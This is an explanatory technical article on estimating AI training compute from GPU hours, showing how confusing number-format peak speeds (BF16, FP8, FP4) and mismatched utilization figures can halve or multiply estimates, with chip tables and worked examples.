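# Precision mismatches in hardware-based training compute estimates

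## How GPU time is turned into a count of operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service.

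Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, so compute gives a rough common scale for models of different design. Researchers also track how fast training compute grows, which Erben and colleagues put at four- to fivefold a year, and some laws, including the EU's AI Act, attach duties to models above a set number of FLOP. Few developers publish the figure, so outsiders usually have to estimate it from what the developer did publish, starting either from the model or from the machines that trained it.

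### The count from the model

Nearly all the arithmetic in a large language model is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter (a number set during training) by one input value and adds the product to a running sum. This takes two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of one).

Then comes the backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change the parameters. It needs two results for every layer of the model: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the same calculation can go on in the layer before. Each result takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did. The backward pass therefore costs four FLOP per parameter per token, and the total is six:

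C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used this rule in 2020, and *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a language model for code, derives it in the same few steps.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parallel blocks, called experts. The computation for that token doesn't use the parameters in the other experts, so P excludes them. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every parameter is active.

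The rule omits attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the text, because the computation it requires grows with the length of the text. For most runs the omission is small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple rule with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the share it left out at roughly 2%.

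Either method can give a wrong total if multiply-adds are counted inconsistently. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add. Chip makers generally count it as two FLOP when they state a peak speed, and *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, uses the same convention. Some profilers (programs that measure what a model computes) count it as one, so their totals are half the correct figure. Assuming the wrong number format can produce an error of the same size, so it is worth ruling out a counting mismatch first.

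### The count from the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models, writes it as

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilization, the share of that peak which the run achieved. Developers often publish N and L already multiplied together, as GPU-hours. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI training.)

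Epoch AI gives the example of iGPT-L, an OpenAI image model. OpenAI reported that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an NVIDIA chip with a peak of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak rate, and a utilization of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI assumed both the 16-bit format and the 30% utilization.

A chip's peak speed is its number of processing blocks multiplied by the operations each block can do per clock cycle and by the clock speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, calculates it for the H100. The chip has 132 processing blocks, each of which can do 4,096 FLOP of 16-bit matrix arithmetic per clock cycle, and its clock runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second for this work. The result is 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which matches NVIDIA's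 published specification. The chip would reach this speed only if every matrix unit were busy in every cycle at full clock speed.

No training run manages that. Chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Utilization measures what is left. Its usual form is model FLOP utilization, or MFU:

U = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak speed

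To calculate model FLOP utilization (MFU), tokens per second and peak speed must refer to the same set of chips. The FLOP per token are calculated from the model, using the rule of six FLOP per parameter or a more detailed version of it, and include only the forward and backward passes. Many runs calculate some intermediate results twice to save memory, and MFU does not count the repeated operations.

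Developers often don't publish utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database, therefore gives priority to counting operations from the model wherever there is enough information to do so. Large runs typically reach 30–50% utilization, and the choice of a value in that range can change the estimate by up to two thirds, even when every other input is agreed.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators. They argue that outsiders can check chip-hours with the help of cloud providers, while developers guard their architectures and the size of their training data more closely. A count from the model can also be wrong. In one 288-GPU job at NVIDIA, Pedersen and colleagues found that the training software assumed larger matrices than the model had and overstated the FLOP about threefold, so the job reported a utilization of 54% when the correct figure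 was 18%. Still, when a model's parameter and token counts are published, Epoch AI seems right to prefer a count from the model, since it avoids the guess that the hardware method requires. The hardware method is useful in the many cases where those numbers are missing, and as a check when they are available.

### Number formats and peak speed

Computers store a fraction in a form similar to scientific notation, with a sign, some digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that sets the scale. A number format fixes how many bits each part gets. More exponent bits give a wider range of sizes, and more mantissa bits give finer steps between neighbouring values.

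| Format | Total bits | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 | 8 | 23 |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but much coarser steps, as the layouts in Lacey (2023) show. FP8 has two variants, suited to different parts of training. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) recommends E4M3 for the parameters and the values that flow forward through the model, and E5M2, which has a wider range, for the gradients of the backward pass. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, so NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of FP4, puts numbers in blocks of 16 that share a scale factor, as *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a report on a family of language models, describes.

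Chips can do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers, because the multipliers take up less space and wires of a given width carry twice as many 8-bit values as 16-bit ones. The arithmetic unit in *TransDot* (2026) is a single circuit that can be divided to do two multiply-adds at a time in FP16, four in FP8 or eight in FP4, and it takes up 37% more area than the design it extends. According to NVIDIA (2022), FP8 on the H100 halves storage and doubles throughput compared with FP16 or BF16. The two 16-bit formats have the same peak throughput, so confusing them doesn't affect an estimate.

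Chip designers choose how much peak throughput rises when the bit width is halved, and it does not always double. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* notes that on the GB300, a later NVIDIA chip, the FP4 peak is three times the FP8 peak.

### What a change of format leaves alone

Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix takes 2mnk FLOP regardless of the number format. If a developer trains the same model on the same tokens in FP8 instead of BF16, the matrices have the same dimensions, so the chips do the same number of multiplications and additions, but on shorter numbers.

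Micikevicius and colleagues trained language models of up to 175 billion parameters twice, once in a 16-bit format and once with the inputs to the matrix multiplications rounded to FP8 values, keeping the architecture and all the training settings fixed. A 22-billion-parameter model ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 7.21 in 16 bits and 7.24 in FP8. The experiment didn't test speed, because FP8 was simulated and the arithmetic was still done in 16 bits or more. The results show that switching to FP8 need not require a bigger model or more data, either of which would have raised the operation count. Low-precision formats add a little work because the software has to rescale numbers to fit a narrow range, but one rescaling covers a whole row of multiply-adds.

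Chips execute slightly more than the 2mnk operations needed to multiply an m×k matrix by a k×n matrix, because they pad matrices to fixed tile sizes. Pedersen and colleagues measured that padding adds 2–3% more operations on average for large, well-aligned matrices. On NVIDIA's GB200 chip, this overhead was nearly identical in FP16, FP8 and FP4.

The main users of these estimates count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Epoch AI applies no multiplier for precision, and the European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever the format. A unit could instead weight operations by their bit length, since an 8-bit multiplication is less work for a chip than a 16-bit one.

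The operation count C does not change with the number format. The chip count N and the training time L need no adjustment for format because both are measured directly, and if FP8 makes a run finish sooner, L is already shorter. The peak throughput H depends on the format by definition, and so does the utilization U, because it is calculated by dividing by H.

Papers use different peaks as the divisor when calculating utilization. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses the peak for the precision in use, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of training and serving systems, always uses the BF16 peak. During a training run on 6,144 GPUs, Pedersen and colleagues switched several times from a mixture of FP4, FP8 and BF16 to BF16 alone while debugging. The FLOP/s per chip stayed roughly constant, but the reported utilization rose because the peak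 in the divisor had fallen.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens in BF16. The training compute estimated from the parameter and token counts is 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The developer used 1,000 chips for 250 hours, or 900,000 seconds. Each chip has a BF16 peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to that of an H100, and the run achieved 40% of that peak. The hardware-based count is therefore 1,000 × 900,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as the earlier count. The numbers in this example are invented so that the two counts match exactly.

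Suppose an outsider looks up the chip, sees 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the row for FP8, and puts that into the formula with the same 40%. The result is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the earlier figure for the same run. To use that much compute, the developer would have needed to train on 4 trillion tokens or train a model with 60 billion parameters.

When a run used FP8, the formula should use the FP8 peak, and utilization must be a share of that peak. If the developer trains the model again in FP8 and finishes in 200 hours instead of 250, each chip averages 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 25% of the FP8 peak.

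| | BF16 run | BF16 run with the FP8 peak by mistake | FP8 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Seconds (L) | 900,000 | 900,000 | 720,000 |
| Peak FLOP/s (H) | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Utilization (U) | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Training compute (C) | 3.6 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ |

The mistake in the middle column is easy to miss. In this case the result looks suspicious because 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP over 900 million chip-seconds is 80% of the BF16 peak, and Epoch AI considers anything over 75% very unlikely even on a single GPU. But if the true utilization had been 25%, the doubled figure would imply 50%, which is high but believable. A rough second estimate may not expose the mistake, since Epoch AI applied both methods to several models and found that the results differed by as much as a factor of 1.7 even without a mistake of this kind. With training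 compute growing four- to fivefold a year, a factor-of-two error moves a model about half a year along the trend.

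## Finding the number format and its peak speed

The peak speed in the hardware formula depends on the exact chip and the run's number format, meaning the format of the inputs to the large matrix multiplications. Keeping other numbers, such as the stored parameters, in a longer format has almost no effect on the peak. Some runs use more than one format for the matrix multiplications, and a later section covers those.

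### Evidence for the format

A technical report by the developer is usually the strongest evidence, because the people who ran the training wrote it and it describes the finished run. A reader still has to match the format to the right run. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes the Allen Institute for AI's software for training mixture-of-experts models and lists speeds for models of 12.9 billion to 1.2 trillion parameters. The 1.2-trillion-parameter model reached its headline speed in MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which blocks of numbers share a scale factor, but the precision differs between configurations, so a reader can't assume the other models used MXFP8 too.

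The chips may not have computed in the format a paper names, so this should also be checked. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) trained language models in 4-bit formats on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the software rounded the inputs to 4-bit values and then ran every matrix multiplication in BF16. This reproduces the rounding errors of FP4 arithmetic, which the researchers wanted to study, but not its speed, so the BF16 peak is the right one for these runs. Micikevicius and colleagues simulated FP8 in much the same way. The words "emulated" and "simulated" identify such cases, and a paper on low-precision training that reports no speed measurements may be another.

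The next place to look is the training code. A configuration file may set the format directly, often under a name such as "dtype" (data type), or a script may call torch.amp, the part of the PyTorch library that runs suitable operations in a shorter format. But developers keep editing code after a run, so the current version may not be the one they used, and a setting may just be the library's default. *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI's study of which formats developers train in, uses the technical report when it conflicts with the code. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can go wrong if a detail appears only in the code.

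Blog posts, interviews and model cards (the short descriptions released with models) are even weaker evidence, because they are brief and a phrase like "trained in FP8" may refer to a whole family of models or to one part of one run.

The chip used for training can rule out some formats. NVIDIA lists no FP8 speed for its A100 chip, so the highest peak that can apply to a training run on A100s is the 16-bit one, 312 TFLOP/s (a TFLOP/s is 10¹² FLOP/s). On some chips, the choice between FP8 and BF16 makes no difference. Google Cloud's documentation page *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the same peak in both formats for the v5p and v6e models of TPU, Google's own AI chip. A chip's support for a format shows only that the developer could have used it, so it is much weaker evidence than a lack of support. NVIDIA was promoting FP8 on the H100 in 2022, but Epoch AI still described FP8 training as emerging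 in May 2025.

Without other evidence, the number format has to be inferred from the training date and what developers usually did at the time. Epoch AI notes that developers typically trained in FP32 before 2019. It assumed FP16 for OpenAI's image model iGPT-L because a major company had trained the model in 2020. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on what similar developers did rather than on evidence from the training run itself.

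Anyone can download the released weights (the file of trained parameters) and see how many bits each number has, but this doesn't prove the training format, because the file can be more or less precise than the format used for training. Low-precision training software usually keeps a main copy of the parameters in FP32, because each training step changes a parameter by a tiny amount that a shorter format could round away. It makes 8-bit copies for the matrix multiplications. Tao and colleagues, who used NVIDIA's B300 chip, have software that works this way and saves the FP32 copy. Someone who inferred the training format from that file would use the B300's FP32 peak of 75 TFLOP/s instead of its FP8 peak of 4,500 TFLOP/s, which is 60 times as high.

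Developers also convert finished models to shorter formats to save memory and reduce running costs. A 4-bit file may therefore hold a model trained entirely in BF16.

### Epoch AI's fallback rule

If nothing settles the format, the estimator needs a default. Epoch AI works through these steps when it estimates compute from hardware:

1. If the paper or its code shows the format, use the chip's peak for that format.
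2. Otherwise, use the 16-bit tensor-core peak, if the chip has one. (Tensor cores are the units in NVIDIA chips that do only matrix arithmetic.)
3. Otherwise, use the ordinary FP16 peak, if the chip runs faster in FP16 and the model came out after 22 June 2017. Epoch AI chose that date for the release of NVIDIA's V100 and a software update that allowed FP16 training on the older P100.
4. Otherwise, use the FP32 peak.

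NVIDIA lists the A100's peak speed as 312 TFLOP/s for 16-bit tensor cores, 78 for ordinary FP16 and 19.5 for FP32, so each is four times the next. An early training run may not have used tensor cores even if its chip had them. Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a medical model that took a week to train on a single V100. Its developers reported neither the precision nor whether they used tensor cores, and Epoch AI thinks this alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. It uses the case to show how an estimate can drop from "confident" (within a factor of three) to "likely" (within a factor of ten).

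When there is no public record of a training run's number format, Epoch AI never assumes TF32, a format that lets tensor cores speed up work on FP32 data, because 16-bit tensor-core speeds are higher on every chip in its dataset. It never assumes FP8 or FP4 either, although the same reasoning could favor them on chips that support them, where they are faster still. For an H100 run that used FP8 without any public record of it, Epoch AI therefore uses a peak of 989 TFLOP/s instead of the correct 1,979.

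This makes the estimate too low, by an amount that depends on the utilization used in the estimate. In the previous section's invented example, a developer trained a model in FP8 on 1,000 chips for 200 hours, at 25% of the FP8 peak. An estimator who knows only the chip and the hours would use the BF16 peak and perhaps the 40% utilization that the BF16 run achieved. The result would be 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 20% below the true 3.6 × 10²³. The gap is this small because the FP8 run was only 1.25 times as fast as the BF16 run. If it had been twice as fast, the estimate would have been half the true figure.

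Defaulting instead to the fastest format the chip supports would overstate the compute of every BF16 run on an H100, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre's advice to use the smallest format would also tend to overstate compute. As long as most developers train in BF16, Epoch AI's default is the better guess for any single model. But its errors are all underestimates, so they don't cancel out over many models. Epoch AI also uses this default when it estimates that faster chips have contributed about 1.4-fold a year to the growth of training compute. Unrecorded FP8 runs would make that figure too low as well.

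### How quickly developers adopt new formats

How often the 16-bit default is wrong depends on how many developers have moved to FP8. The main source of adoption figures is a study by Epoch AI, which started from 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025 and collected their technical reports and public code where available. A script searched the text for terms such as "fp16" and "mixed_precision" and kept the 3,000 characters on either side of each match. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 first extracted findings and supporting evidence from each source's passages, then weighed the findings for each model against one another and assigned the model a label.

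This identified the number format of 272 of the 837 models, about a third. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on a set of more than 1,500 models that included less notable ones. It identified the format of 570 and found very similar trends.

Epoch AI's staff checked the format of 194 entries by hand and found that the script had mislabeled 8, or 4%. (The notes for Epoch AI's database give the same rate for 192 models.) Most of the errors came from cases where the format had to be inferred from context, such as the hardware of the time or a library's defaults. In some of these cases the sources conflicted, and in others the model gave a definite label based on weak evidence. Labels based on a plain statement in a report are therefore probably more reliable than the average suggests, and inferred labels less reliable.

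Epoch AI merged the label "FP16" with "FP16 / Mixed", reasoning that mixed-precision runs do most of their computation in the shorter format. This is sensible for charting trends, but someone estimating a single run's compute should check the original source.

FP16 and BF16 each gained some early users in their first two years, reached half of models by about the third and became the default within five. If FP8 does the same, Epoch AI expects it to be standard by around 2028, with 4-bit training possibly following later. Two cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and both were moves to 16 bits, where training is easier to keep stable than at 8 or 4.

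For estimates of the largest models, a bias in the data matters more than the forecast. Epoch AI could not find the format of many prominent recent models, because their developers now publish less about training. It also found that early adopters of a new format tend to be near the frontier, often around or above the 90th percentile of that year's models by compute. These findings suggest that FP8 is more common among large undocumented runs than among models whose format is known. Outsiders are most likely to need the fallback rule for those undocumented runs, where it is also most likely to give too low a peak.

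Evidence since May 2025 comes from individual projects rather than a new count. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *InfiR2*, attributed the slow spread of FP8 to the lack of a complete open-source training recipe, and offered one. A year later, Tao and colleagues reported FP8 training on up to 512 GPUs. FP4 is less established. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026) compares recipes on medium-scale language models and leaves larger production runs to future work, although the 6,144-GPU NVIDIA run described by Pedersen and colleagues used FP4 for part of its arithmetic. Hardware support is also spreading beyond NVIDIA. Google Cloud reports that native FP4 doubles matrix-unit throughput on its newer TPU 8t. A 16-bit default is therefore a safer guess for a run from 2023 than for one from 2026.

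### Peak speeds by chip

A reader who knows the number format and the chip can look up the peak speed in the table. The peaks are given in TFLOP/s and are dense, meaning that the chip carries out every multiplication.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | FP8 ÷ BF16 | FP4 ÷ BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | none | none | – | – |
| H100 and H800, SXM board | 989 | 1,979 | none | 2 | – |
| H100 and H800, PCIe board | 756 | 1,513 | none | 2 | – |
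| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2 | 4 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 4 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 2 | 6 |
| GB300 (per GPU) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2 | 6 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 4.4 | 8.75 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 918 | none | 1 | – |
| Google Ironwood (TPU7x) | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | 2 | – |

These figures come from the makers' documents, after some arithmetic. NVIDIA gives totals for a server of eight GPUs for the B200 and B300, and for a rack of 72 for the GB300. Many of the printed speeds also assume structured sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips numbers that are zero in a fixed pattern. The dense speed is usually half the sparse speed, but not for FP4 on the B300. NVIDIA prints 144,000 TFLOP/s with sparsity and 108,000 without for eight GPUs, so the dense peak is 13,500 per GPU, while halving the sparse speed would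 give 9,000. The H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for sale in China, has slower links between chips but the same matrix speeds as the H100 on the same type of board.

The B200 and B300 have the same BF16 and FP8 peaks, but NVIDIA raised the FP4 peak by half on the B300, from 9,000 to 13,500. The FP4 peak is therefore 4 times the BF16 peak of 2,250 on the B200 and 6 times on the B300. An estimator who used the FP4 peak for a BF16 run and left the utilization unchanged would overstate the training compute by the same factor.

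Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, has a preliminary FP8 peak 4.4 times its BF16 peak, so confusing the two formats throws off a compute estimate by more than twice the factor it would on an H100. On the TPU v6e, the same mistake doesn't affect the estimate because the two peaks are equal.

Some rows on specification sheets are also easy to confuse. The A100's 8-bit peak of 624 trillion operations per second is for INT8, which stores whole numbers, and can't be used as an FP8 peak. The INT8 and FP8 peaks are equal on the H100, but on the B300 INT8 runs at less than a twentieth of the FP8 speed. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists an FP4 peak of 50,000 TFLOP/s for inference (running a finished model) and 35,000 for training. The inference figure assumes sparsity, so the training figure is the right one for estimating training compute.

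### One name, several boards

A chip's name often covers several products with different peak speeds. NVIDIA sells the H100 as an SXM module, which mounts on a special server board, and as a PCIe card, which fits a standard slot. In NVIDIA's datasheet (2023), the SXM version's peak speed is 31% higher in both BF16 and FP8. Both versions have 80 GB of memory, but their memory bandwidth differs, at 3.35 TB/s for the SXM version and 2 TB/s for the PCIe version, so bandwidth can identify which one was used. The H800 also comes in these two forms, which causes confusion in estimates for DeepSeek-V3. The A100's SXM and PCIe versions have the same peak speed.

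The H100 NVL's peak speed is harder to find because NVIDIA changed what its published figure covers. The 2023 datasheet lists 3,958 TFLOP/s in BF16 with sparsity for a pair of cards with 188 GB of memory in total. A later edition lists 1,671 TFLOP/s for a single card with 94 GB. Someone who halved the older figure to remove sparsity and took the result for one GPU would use 1,979 TFLOP/s, about 2.4 times the 836 that the later edition implies. The number wouldn't look odd, because it is also the correct FP8 peak for an H100 SXM.

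With the newer chips, it is easy to mistake which unit a peak speed describes. The GPU in a GB200 system has an 11% higher peak than the B200 that NVIDIA sells in eight-GPU servers, though NVIDIA (2026) calls both "Blackwell GPUs" in its datasheet. The GPU in the GB200 can draw up to 1,200 watts, and the B200 up to 1,000. NVIDIA also uses "GB200" for a "superchip" that combines two GPUs with an ordinary processor, and gives the superchip's BF16 speed as 10,000 TFLOP/s with sparsity. The dense peak of one GPU is a quarter of that, or 2,500 TFLOP/s. If a developer reports using 1,000 GB200s, the estimator must check whether that means 1,000 GPUs or 2,000.

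A similar problem arises with the chip count for Google's Ironwood. Each chip consists of two halves. JAX, Google's machine learning library, shows them as separate devices, so a server with four chips appears as eight devices. Multiplying the device count from a training log by the peak speed of a whole chip doubles the estimate, whatever the number format.

Headline figures that assume sparsity can also distort comparisons between chips. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists a dense BF16 speed of 2,250 TFLOP/s for the B200 next to a sparse BF16 speed of 5,000 TFLOP/s for the B300.

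Epoch AI's catalogue of AI chips lists speeds by precision and has separate entries for different boards, such as "NVIDIA A100 SXM4 40 GB". It is a convenient place to look up a peak speed once the estimator knows which board the developer used.

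## Matching the utilization figure to the peak speed

The hardware formula multiplies peak speed by utilization, and utilization is itself a fraction of some peak. Both must refer to the same peak.

### The error from a mismatched pair

Let A be the speed each chip actually achieved, in model FLOP per second. Training compute is then N × L × A, the number of chips times the seconds they ran times the speed of each. A developer who divides A by a peak P reports a utilization of A ÷ P. If an estimator multiplies that figure by another peak, Q, the result is

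N × L × Q × (A ÷ P) = (N × L × A) × (Q ÷ P)

If utilization was measured against a peak speed P but is multiplied by a different peak Q, the compute estimate is off by a factor of exactly Q/P, however long or efficient the run was. On an H100, multiplying a utilization measured against the BF16 peak by the FP8 peak doubles the estimate, and the opposite mistake halves it.

The formula does not include the run's number format. A utilization measured against the BF16 peak gives the right total when used with the BF16 peak, even if the chips computed in FP8. In the first section's invented example, the FP8 run reached 25% of the FP8 peak, which is the same speed as 50% of the BF16 peak, so either pair gives the right total. An estimator using a published utilization therefore needs to know which peak the developer divided by, but not which format the run used.

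In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) measured the training speed of an 8-billion-parameter language model in FP4 and reported a "bfloat16 model FLOP utilization" of 86.3%. The divisor was a BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, so each GPU achieved about 2,160 TFLOP/s. A GPU with that BF16 peak has an FP4 peak of 10,000 or 15,000 TFLOP/s, depending on the GPU model. Someone who multiplied 86.3% by the FP4 peak because the run used FP4 would overstate the compute four- or sixfold. The 86.3% measures speed relative to the BF16 peak, and utilization relative to the FP4 peak was 22% or less.

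### Which peak developers divide by

Some developers state the divisor. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, on a mixture-of-experts language model from the company Reflection, gives it as 2,250 TFLOP/s, the dense BF16 peak of a B300. Utilization relative to that peak was 21% during steady-state pretraining (the main stage of training). The peak matches the training format, because Reflection trained mainly in BF16, with FP32 for a few sensitive steps. The report's abstract mentions FP8 and NVFP4 only in connection with running the finished model.

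The right peak to multiply by the 21% utilization is 2,250 TFLOP/s, because Reflection divided by that number to get the 21%. Reflection lists its chips as GB300s, though, and the table in the previous section gives a GB300 GPU a BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s. Using that peak instead would overstate the compute by about 11% (2,500/2,250 ≈ 1.11).

The utilization must also cover the same hours as the GPU time. Reflection used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, which at 21% of 2,250 TFLOP/s comes to 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The count from the model's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens is only 3.3 × 10²⁴. Most of the gap comes from interruptions. Training slowed after each restart, which lowered the average utilization to 18%, and only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that Reflection kept. Correcting for both lowers the hardware estimate to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 9% of the count from parameters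 and tokens. Ignoring the interruptions would have caused an error of about 1.6 times, nearly as large as the error from confusing BF16 with FP8.

*CCL-Bench 1.0* always divides by the BF16 peak to calculate utilization. This has hardly mattered for FP8 so far, because the case studies used A100s and TPU v6e chips, neither of which has an FP8 peak above its BF16 peak. If someone adds an FP8 run on H100s, its utilization will look twice as high as it would against the FP8 peak.

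A fixed divisor suits a benchmark because, on a given chip, higher utilization then always means more model FLOP per second. Dividing by the peak of the format in use shows how close the chip came to its limit in that format. This suits *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, which uses utilization to predict GPU power draw. In *LLMQ*, a paper on software for training language models on gaming GPUs, Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) adjust the peak for the share of operations in each format, as the next section explains. Pedersen and colleagues divided by the H100's BF16 peak for 608 training jobs and by an adjusted peak for a run that mixed three formats, so the convention can change even within a paper.

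| Source | Format of the runs | Peak in the divisor |
|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Mainly BF16 | BF16 |
| *CCL-Bench 1.0* | Any | BF16 |
| Hu | FP4 | BF16 |
| *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* | Any | Format in use |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | BF16, or FP8 with some BF16 | Adjusted for the mix |

DeepSeek-V3, an FP8 run with a published utilization of 38.94%, raises the same question, and a later section works through it.

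If a developer gives a utilization without naming the peak, the estimator can often recover it from the training speed:

peak = tokens per second per chip × FLOP per token ÷ utilization

Hu's model has 8 billion parameters and processed 37,200 tokens per second on each GPU. At six FLOP per parameter per token and 86.3% utilization, this implies a peak of about 2,100 TFLOP/s. That is somewhat below the true divisor of 2,500 because the six-FLOP rule leaves out attention, which is a sizeable part of the work when each training sequence has 8,192 tokens. The estimate is rough, but it is so far below the FP4 peak of 10,000 that the divisor can't have been that figure.

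An unusually high utilization is another sign of a precision mismatch. Epoch AI considers anything over 75% very unlikely, so a figure like Hu's suggests that the run used a faster format than the one whose peak speed was used as the divisor. This isn't proof, because Schultheis and Alistarh reached 85% with a small model in plain BF16 on a gaming GPU.

### Achieved speed per GPU

A developer can avoid the problem by publishing A itself, usually as "TFLOP/s per GPU". Training compute is then N × L × A, so readers don't need to look up a peak speed or identify the number format.

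Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports a training speed of 390 TFLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, using FP8 and 32,000 GPUs. Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model that was still in training when Meta announced it. Meta doesn't give a utilization percentage or name the GPU. If the GPUs were H100 SXMs, 390 TFLOP/s is 39% of the BF16 peak or 20% of the FP8 peak.

Both percentages are correct, but either can mislead when quoted without its peak speed. A reader who learns that Behemoth ran in FP8 "at 39% utilization" might multiply 39% by 1,979 and get 772 TFLOP/s, almost twice the true speed. A reader who sees 20% might conclude that Meta's chips ran at half the speed of those in a BF16 run at 40%, when the two speeds were about the same. Readers also can't calculate how much Meta gained from FP8 using the 390 TFLOP/s, because Meta didn't publish a BF16 speed for the same model.

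Meta didn't say in its announcement how long training took, so the hardware estimate is missing L. Epoch AI used the other method, based on parameters and training data, to make a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Behemoth. This matches six FLOP per active parameter per token, with 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens. At 390 TFLOP/s on each of 32,000 GPUs, that much computation would take about 48 days. The speed is therefore plausible, though Meta would have needed longer if the run had many interruptions.

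An estimator who has the achieved speed should still check what the developer counted. The speed may include repeated operations, which a count based on the model leaves out. Meta presents its 390 TFLOP/s as an example of high model FLOP utilization, which suggests that this figure excludes repeated operations. The speed may also be a steady-state figure, like Beam's 21%, and therefore higher than the average over the whole run.

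### Utilization borrowed from other runs

Developers often publish neither a utilization nor an achieved speed, so the estimator has to use a typical value from other runs. Most documented runs used BF16. If the run being estimated used FP8, its chips probably achieved a different speed from those in the runs that supplied the value, so Q/P no longer gives the error.

Suppose a typical BF16 run reaches a utilization u of the BF16 peak B, so its chips work at u × B. Let s be the realized speed-up from FP8, which is the training throughput in FP8 divided by the throughput of the same model on the same chips in BF16. The chips in the FP8 run then work at s × u × B.

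Multiplying u by the FP8 peak, which is 2B on most recent NVIDIA chips, gives a speed of 2 × u × B and makes the estimate too high by a factor of 2/s. Using the BF16 peak gives a speed of u × B and makes the estimate too low by a factor of s.

With a speed-up of 1.4 and a borrowed utilization of 40%, H100s achieve 1.4 × 0.4 × 989, or 554 TFLOP/s. Multiplying the borrowed utilization by the FP8 peak gives 792 TFLOP/s, which is 1.43 times too high, while using the BF16 peak gives 396 TFLOP/s, which is 1.4 times too low. The table shows the estimate as a multiple of the true compute for several speed-ups.

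| Realized speed-up (s) | Estimate with the FP8 peak (2/s) | Estimate with the BF16 peak (1/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 1.4 | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

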